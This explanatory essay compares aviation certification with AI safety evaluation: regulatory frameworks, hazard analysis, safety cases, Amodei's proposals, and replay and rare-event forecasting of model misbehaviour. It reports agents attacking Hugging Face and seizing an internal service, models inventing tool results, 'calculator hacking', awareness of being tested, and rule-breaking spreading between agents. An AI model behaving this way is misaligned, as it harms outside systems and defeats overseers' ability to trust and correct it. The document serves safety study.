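The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In late October, the European working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, due on December 31. The first edition leaves out reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, and the group plans a separate document on it for June 2027.

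European regulators also consider how much a system leaves to people. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it distinguishes four levels of AI. A level 0 system processes information with no link to decisions. A level 1 system assists people, a level 2 system acts on its own while people oversee it, and a level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention.

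An applicant has to define the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that it performs safely in them. EASA also asks how the developer selected and labeled the training data, and whether the data represent those conditions. It warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished its rules for machine learning. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not responded to the public comments as of September 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. A concept paper released in June (EASA, 2026) extends EASA's technical guidance to level 3 and reinforcement learning.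 Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the FAA is also developing guidance.

### A neural network for avoiding collisions

Researchers have built experimental neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks direct a drone's turns when another aircraft comes close. In this simplified version, a network receives the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, the drone's own speed, and the network's last instruction. It then outputs an instruction to keep going, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right.

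| | What engineers can specify | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | One of five instructions for each encounter | Compare with a slower calculation of the best turn |
| Operating conditions | One other aircraft, within limits on distance and speed | Show that the network hands over control outside those limits |
| Training data | Encounters from every part of the permitted range | Count the examples in each part, including rare head-on encounters |
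| Model | One frozen version with a part number | Confirm the version before flight |
| Authority | May steer the drone until a pilot on the ground overrides it | Simulate wrong instructions and slow pilots |

Engineers can test the network almost exhaustively. Trying 100 values of each number with each of the five possible last instructions gives 50 billion cases, which a computer running a million cases a second would finish in about 14 hours. The network could still go wrong between tested values, but it is small enough that mathematical tools can sometimes prove a rule for a whole range of inputs, for example that the network never outputs a right turn when another aircraft is close on the right.

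Engineers can also list the ways this network may fail. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a common method that uses guidewords as prompts. For this network, "omission" would mean no turn when the drone needs one, and "commission" a turn when nothing is nearby. "Too much" would be a sharp turn when a gentle one would do, and "other than" a left turn instead of a right. With five possible instructions, there are only 20 ways to give a wrong one, because each correct instruction has four wrong alternatives. Engineers can simulate each error and judge how much harm it would do.

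The quality of the analysis depends on which operating conditions engineers choose. For example, tests with one other aircraft reveal little about an encounter with two. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a gap here in EASA's framework, which sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into requirements for a neural network. Two drones with the same neural network could also share a fault that makes them turn toward each other.

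The draft standard might not cover even this network. If a wrong turn could send the drone into an airliner, the hazard assessment would require a level above C, the highest the draft covers. Engineers could reduce the network's authority, for instance by adding conventional software that blocks dangerous turns. They would then have to show that the conventional software works, which they already know how to do.

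### Hazard analysis for a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model has no comparable list of functions. The guideword "omission" means failing to do something the system should do, so it is useful only if you know what the system is for. McDermid and colleagues point out that guidewords suit conventional systems because the systems' tight scope makes it clear what counts as a deviation. They think adapting the method to general-purpose AI needs more research.

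The number of possible inputs is also far larger. A prompt of 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms, though most are gibberish. Size alone would not rule out an analysis. An aircraft's speed can take infinitely many values, but engineers can test a sample because a wing behaves much the same at 300 knots as at 301. With a language model, changing one word of a request can change the answer completely. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on who receives it. An arithmetic mistake is trivial for someone taking a quiz but can be dangerous for someone calculating a drug dose.

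McDermid and colleagues distinguish downstream safety, the analysis of a system in its actual use, from upstream safety, the analysis of a model before anyone has chosen a use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the main danger is that it might press too hard on a frail person, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. An analysis done without knowing where the robot will work would either miss both dangers or have to cover every possible workplace.

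This difficulty existed before AI. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to the rear axle, to each front wheel or to all the wheels separately. The researcher found that covering every arrangement was more complex than analyzing an actual car, even though a motor can go in only a few places.

Under one proposal, developers could share what they know about how a model tends to go wrong, and those who deploy it could work out what this means in their setting. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from their training data, so a carmaker could ask whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to confuse its self-driving cars. Existing regulators would approve such uses. A maritime agency, for instance, would assess an AI that plans voyages. A national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general-purpose models and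 dangers that cross sectors, such as a simultaneous failure of booking systems for every kind of transport.

This division of work is sensible for uses that already have a regulator. It helps less with an agent that makes its own plan, because nobody downstream chose the use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on a test they had been assigned. To anticipate the attack, a hazard analysis of the test would have had to include Hugging Face, which was not part of it.

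### Safety cases

Developers could also organize their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, arguments and evidence. One claim might be that the network never turns the drone toward a nearby aircraft. The evidence would be a mathematical proof that this holds for a range of inputs, and the argument would explain why that range covers every encounter the drone will have.

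Lee and colleagues think that classical safety cases need a fixed design and known ways of failing, and that modern AI undermines both requirements. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may also change the model, making it impossible for the company to keep the approved version unchanged.

A third difficulty is that evaluators often have no correct answer to compare the model with. They may then argue that it does no worse than an existing system, even if nobody ever approved that system. Small declines can add up when each model becomes the standard for the next. Suppose every new model fails 10 percent more often than the one before, too small a difference for the tests to detect. After ten generations, the failure rate would be 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰), although every comparison had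 looked acceptable. Comparing every model with the same reference model would avoid this.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and want developers to keep updating the case as new evidence arrives. They try the method on a system with a defined job, helping a government evaluate tenders. Developers can use the templates to notice that evidence is missing, but not to produce it.

McDermid and colleagues review a proposal that sets out four possible safety arguments for the most capable models. A developer may argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls prevent it from doing so, that it can be trusted to behave as intended, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. They are most skeptical of the last argument, because an adviser trained on similar data may have the same blind spots. They also see merit in having a red team, a group that tries to make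 the system fail, write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator, which would help when the evidence in a safety case is accurate but incomplete.

### Amodei's proposal for an AI version of the FAA

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that the most capable AI models should go through technical testing and auditing as airplanes do, and that the government should block or reverse a release that falls short. He had earlier favored weaker laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and incidents, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have required pointless work while missing the real danger. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model might do to computer security.

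The strongest argument for the proposal is that the government only needs to stop a small number of very bad outcomes, not understand everything a model does, and it shouldn't have to rely on the judgment of a company that profits from the release. The framework Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay names four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

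These developers would test their models for the four risks and publish the results. They would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. An agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random to keep companies from choosing lenient ones.

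Anthropic sets out several options for enforcement. An agency might fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act if the developer skipped the required work, the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. A law could limit the agency's power by requiring it to go to court and forbidding it to rely on its own opinion of the risk.

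Despite the comparison with airplanes, parts of this framework resemble a grounding order more than a type certificate. It bases intervention on the risk from models "as deployed". Developers would publish a full risk report every six months. At the recent pace, nearly four models would successively lead Epoch AI's index in that time. Developers would also have to document each new model that is materially more capable, but the framework doesn't clearly require an outside evaluator to finish assessing the model before its release.

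It is still stronger than OpenAI's proposal, which came out eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment, and that most of what the proposal needs does not exist yet. Anthropic likewise admits that no mature industry of independent evaluators exists.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

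Generality is less of a problem for the four risks, because testing for a capability doesn't require knowing how people will use the model. A forecaster estimating an accident rate needs to know what people use a model for and how often. An evaluator can test whether a model can help a non-expert make a known biological weapon without knowing either. The evaluator can specify the task, the tools and what counts as success, much as engineers can for the drone's network, and a single success shows that the model has the capability.

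Seeing no success is weaker evidence. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who try 100 times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success (0.999¹⁰⁰), while someone who tries 10,000 times is almost certain to see at least one. Someone with a better harness may also succeed where the evaluators failed, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests.

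For hacking, developers may already be unable to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's simulated company network in every run it finished. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will stop misuse, but safeguards sometimes fail. In 2025, McDermid and colleagues looked at published tests and found that attempts to get past safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases. Safety engineers in other fields might aim for one unsafe failure in a million uses, though the acceptable rate would depend on the use.

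Several safeguards, like redundant aircraft parts, do much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 1 attack in 100 together miss 1 in 10,000 if they fail independently. If a tenth of the attacks that fool the first filter always fool the second, because both use the same underlying model, about 1 attack in 900 gets through. McDermid and colleagues suggest that developers could set targets for how often the safeguards have to intervene. They think this should still keep the risk acceptable, because several safeguards would have to fail before an attack did harm.

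Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to test this way, because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol in AISI's simulations but was flagged less often in OpenAI's. Capability tests also miss failures outside the four risks, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

### Capture and speed

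Critics worry that an AI regulator would come to serve the companies it regulates (regulatory capture). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised this objection to a later version of Amodei's proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks rules made for companies with many lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

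The June framework partly addresses this with thresholds that exempt small companies and limits on the agency that are meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. But a growing company would take on the full burden once it passed the thresholds, and large developers would have more influence over how the agency interprets the rules. In aviation, for example, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX's flight manual.

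Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organization, supports many of Amodei's ideas and objects mainly to Anthropic's conduct. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm is imminent. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal system. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

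State legislation gives some support to the worry about capture. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest state bills on AI failed, while modest ones that match the industry's own practice became law. Companies may have used their influence, or legislators may have preferred rules they already knew companies could follow.

A separate objection is that an approval process that took years, as aircraft certification does, would outlast the models it examined. A shorter one might be workable. Anthropic made at least ten releases in about nine months of 2026. If each had needed a three-month review, evaluators would have had about three of its models under review at once (10 ÷ 9 × 3). The evaluators would mainly need enough skilled staff, and users would have to wait three months for improvements, including better safeguards. Many of the releases were small updates that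 might not need a full review, but a regulator would need a way to recognize these, and the version number would not have been enough to classify GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei concluded that testing finished models was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he fears that a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He is forecasting something far worse than its only close precedent, so the forecast depends heavily on how fast he expects capabilities to grow.

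He proposes that developers first admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with ongoing access similar to an employee's. Democratic countries and their companies would then coordinate limits on the pace of development, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI soon promised the same. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models. This arrangement is modeled on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.

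Such access could reveal problems that a test of the finished product misses. A type certificate for the 737 MAX could not show that workers would later leave bolts out of a door plug. An evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the agents' messages one team noticed in May with those the incident response leaders misjudged in July. But evaluators can also overlook things, and they would need the authority to make someone act.

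Companies have been less open than the promise suggests. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that developers let evaluators in but withhold some of the access an employee would have, partly to protect intellectual property. For example, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress had almost doubled in a year, mainly because the company used its own AI, but that Anthropic concealed much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

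Zvi also doubts that written reports and tests will constrain a company that wants to evade them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. An embedded evaluator could at least compare what a company reports with what its staff do.

### Waiting before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a five-part law in November: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and broader limits on the pace of development. According to Diario TI, the law would let regulators block training and internal use as well as public release. Covering training and internal use is important because unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

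The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that period, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

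The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how much a wait might reveal. OpenAI discovered four of its five incidents with known dates within two weeks, and the fifth after 22 days. Anthropic and Google took two to three months to discover their models' break-ins. A 14-day wait would have been long enough to discover most of OpenAI's problems but not the other two companies', and 90 days might have been enough for nearly all of them. The comparison is imperfect because the wait would begin when training ends, and some of these incidents happened during training. Developers also need time to understand and fix what they find.

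A wait would mainly stop each model from speeding up work on its immediate successor. It would not necessarily delay the successor's release, because people and older models could keep working on it. If a 90-day wait had begun with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, that model could not have helped build Opus 4.7, which came out 70 days later. It would have had about three weeks to help with Opus 4.8.

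Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, far longer than Anthropic's six weeks, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

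AI developers have less time to learn between designs than aviation does. Releasing models less often would help with failures that become visible in use and take weeks to investigate, but it could also make each change larger. If the best models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a new leader every seven weeks would score about 2 points higher than the last, and one every 14 weeks about 4 points higher. The previous model's record would then be a worse guide to the new model, unless capabilities also grew more slowly.

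Amodei's fifth principle addresses this by letting the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't propose values for them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that scientists cannot yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so official approval might only make dangerous development look safe. Their objection is strongest for loss of control, where evaluators still disagree about which of two existing models behaves better.

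Even with more time, AI would still differ from aircraft in several ways. Customers would still attach new tools to a model after its approval, and people would still look for ways past its safeguards. Developers would still lack a theory that predicts a model's behavior from its design. With another year, OpenAI would have learned more about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it probably wouldn't have learned that Astra would mistake an automated reply for consent.

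## Testing the next AI model on past conversations before release

Besides studying the previous model's record, an AI developer can give a new model the conversations people had with the old one and count how often the new model misbehaves. To do the same, an aircraft manufacturer would have to repeat a million past flights with a new airliner. OpenAI described tests of this kind in December 2025 under the name production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, then compared the forecasts from such replays with how OpenAI's GPT-5 models behaved in public use.

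### How a replay works

The researchers draw a random sample of the messages users sent to the current model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, and the new model writes the next reply. Another model, the grader, checks the reply for a list of misbehaviors, and an automated audit looks for kinds not on the list. The share of replies that fail is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

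The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed names and account identifiers. The researchers left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, the programming agent Codex, and customers who connect their own software to the models. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove many of the agents that could do the most damage.

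Of the 20 categories on the list, 11 cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other 9 mostly cover forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. Sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed in the GPT-4o update, has no category of its own, so the audit would have to find it. The grader can also be wrong. If it misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are too low.

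### The forecast for GPT-5.4

The table shows rates per 100,000 replies. The first six rows are the categories where the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed most from the observed rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
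| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Noting in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

In four of the first six rows, the rate moved in the forecast direction. In the other two, the forecast was for a large improvement, but the model got worse. The forecast for the browser trick was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error in the table.

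OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error across releases of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, that assumption also has a median error of about 1.5. Replaying past conversations gave a closer forecast than the assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

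Replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which OpenAI considers the most important to get right. But nobody knows before a release which categories these will be, and choosing them afterwards biases the comparison against the no-change forecast because they are the categories where it was most wrong.

Replay is more useful for predicting whether a failure will become more or less common. The researchers replay past conversations with both the old and the new model, so a flaw in the simulation that affects both equally cancels out. Across three releases, they correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of forbidden content. OpenAI's existing test, built from difficult prompts on which earlier models had failed, got 7 right. That test was a weak baseline for this purpose, since OpenAI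 warned in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on those prompts do not represent average use.

The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 also came too late to inform its release. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, when the model was already public. They did this one day before they looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the second set to the outcome. The March forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change.

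### Calculator hacking and flight simulators

The browser trick, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only important new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they ran the audit on a replay of GPT-5.1, it found the trick, though only in retrospect. OpenAI's summary says in one place that the method can catch the trick before release, but the paper more carefully says the audit would have caught it. Finding one common failure is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit would find others.

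After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference came from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

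Flight simulators can mislead in the same way. After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing corrected simulator software that had understated the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. Test flights avoid this problem because the aircraft and the air are real, but engineers choose the conditions and can afford only a limited number of flights. The 777 made 1,000 before it was approved for long routes. A replay uses real requests in enormous numbers, but their surroundings are artificial. Both methods have Downer's problem of relevance, though developers can at least measure how much the artificial part of a replay matters.

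### One failure in 100 million queries

By OpenAI's own estimate, replay cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in 100 million queries:

chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests = 1 − (1 − 0.00000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

expected cases in 10 billion uses = 10,000,000,000 × 0.00000001 = 100

If a behavior occurs about once in 100 million conversations, even 1.3 million tests would have only about a 1.3 percent chance of revealing it. A developer would almost certainly miss it in testing and then see it about a hundred times in 10 billion conversations with users. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) likewise expect events unseen in development to become prominent at the scale of public use.

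A rate of 1 in 100 million can arise in two ways. Every query might carry the same tiny risk, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Or one query in 100 million might trigger the behavior almost every time. A tester can discover the behavior in the first case by asking any one question many times, but in the second case has to find a question that triggers it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that asking a model the same question many times can reveal harmful answers that asking once would miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get past safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, and 74 percent harmfully at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times.

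Sampling on that scale is expensive, so they alter the model to make it misbehave more often and then correct for the alteration. The technique is called importance sampling. Each harmful answer gets a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Each harmful answer from the altered model is weighted by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all answers estimates how often the original model would cause harm. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of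 ChatGPT or Claude normally don't have.

They also found that innocent rewording can change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question, but a 19 percent chance for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A harmless answer to an old question is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when someone else words it differently.

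### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Rare dangerous queries call for a different approach, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed one. They begin by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model will show the unwanted behavior. Even if no test fails, some queries come closer to failure than others. They convert each probability to a score that spreads out very small values:

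ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Next they take the ten highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that its logarithm falls along a roughly straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

They fit a and b, then extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one at which S equals 1/n:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

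Converting back gives the probability for the riskiest query that a developer should expect among n:

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p, the riskiest query's chance of producing the behavior, by the same factor. Suppose p is 1 in 10⁶ for 100 queries and 1 in 10⁴ for 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by another third with each further step, to 2.67 at 10,000 queries, 1.78 at 100,000 and 1.19 at a million, which is a chance of about 1 in 15. A developer whose riskiest test query produced the behavior once in 10,000 attempts should therefore expect someone to find a much riskier one.

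Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Their forecasts of the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful text were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, and were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. The average error was much lower, a factor of about 1.5, in a smaller set of tests where they sampled whole answers and checked them for useful instructions.

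Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries, reusing some queries to reach that number. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they regard as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But to reach 10 billion, the line on that plot would have to stay straight for another five orders of magnitude beyond the 90,000 queries they checked.

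### When the line misses

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

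Part of the explanation is that a test set may contain no queries of a rare kind. If one query in 5,000 belongs to an unusually dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million contains about 200. When the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues may have seen the opposite bias, with forecasts of the riskiest query too low only 34 percent of the time, because their queries were probably more alike than those of real users. For each substance, a model had written all the queries from the same instruction.

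Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting the risk of unseen queries, but under easier conditions. They used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst of the other 70 percent, so the forecast covered only about 2.3 times as many queries as it was based on.

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to change the model rather than the forecasting method, training it so that its riskiest queries fall closer to the line. In a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Aviation's design stability is somewhat similar, because manufacturers limit what they build partly to keep it predictable.

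Training a model to be predictable can also make it more dangerous. In one version without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The researchers trained only models of at most 8 billion parameters. A less intrusive form of the training improved forecasts on the toxic prompts by a smaller factor, about three.

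### Uses missing from old conversations

Replaying old conversations tests a new model only on what people asked of the old one. Suppose 2 percent of sessions use a new ability, and those sessions fail 50 times as often as the rest. The replay includes none of them, so even if its forecast is right for the other sessions, the overall failure rate will be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.98 times the forecast.

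OpenAI says changes in use have so far caused less error than the simulation itself. Williams and colleagues checked this by replaying GPT-5.4 on both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The results differed by at most a factor of 2.5, and they think developers can reduce this difference by using only the most recent conversations. In a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week while one model was in service than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

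Much older conversations still have some predictive value. Conversation logs are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot use them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, a little better than chance.

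This is reasonable evidence that ordinary chat changes slowly. The tests involved successive chat models with similar abilities, so they do not cover cases where a new model gains a substantially new ability. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence that the method would still work in such cases.

### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's task is harder to replay than a chat because outside systems respond to what the agent does. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and by the time of the replay, the files and websites it used have changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would let it cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

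OpenAI avoids this problem by having another model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. The simulator could consult the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A third model then saw the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce.

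GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in simulated work as in real work. For its successor, GPT-5.5, the simulation forecast more misalignment in most categories. The paper gives no observed rates for GPT-5.5 to check this forecast against.

A convincing imitation may still be wrong where accuracy matters most. The original record is less helpful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, and a new kind of failure is likely to involve such a path. For example, a model imitating the internal service that OpenAI's agents took over in June could easily have returned a plausible error message where the real service gave them access.

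### When a model recognizes a test

If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, every forecast of misbehavior from that test is too low. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled about 99 to 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. It mistook real conversations for tests mostly because some users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

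An invented example shows why the similarity between the last two figures matters. Suppose a model fails 100 times in 100,000 replies when it thinks a conversation is real and 10 times when it suspects a test:

traditional evaluation: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 11 failures

replay: 0.051 × 10 + 0.949 × 100 ≈ 95 failures

real use: 0.054 × 10 + 0.946 × 100 ≈ 95 failures

The traditional evaluation gives a rate almost nine times too low, while the replay's rate is nearly exact. Replays can support a forecast even if the model labels some of them as tests, as long as it is equally likely to label real use as a test.

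The researchers also looked for signs of suspicion in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. It reasoned about how people oversee it in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 0.076 percent of replays, compared with 62 to 76 percent in two groups of alignment evaluations. This measure works only if models write down what influences them. Williams and colleagues warn that future models' reasoning may be harder to read, or that the models may learn to hide their intentions. Later models may also notice differences between replays and real conversations that GPT-5.2 missed.

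### Failures that spread between agents

Williams and colleagues replay one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of a conversation did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This result may hold for a person chatting with a model, but it is weaker evidence about groups of agents, such as the hundreds that joined the July attack on Hugging Face through a shared message board.

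A replay could show the new model messages from other agents and count how often it joins in. But those messages would come from the old model's agents, and the new model's agents might write more persuasive ones or find a different place to leave them.

Small errors also grow when agents copy one another. Suppose that each agent that breaks a rule leads R others to do the same, on average. If R is below 1, one rule-breaker eventually produces a group of

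1 ÷ (1 − R)

agents, including itself. With R = 0.8, the average group has five. If the true value is 1.5 times higher, an error no larger than OpenAI's median, R is 1.2 and the behavior can keep spreading until few agents are left to join.

Running hundreds of copies of the new model together would be a more direct test, but the developer would first need better containment than OpenAI had in July.
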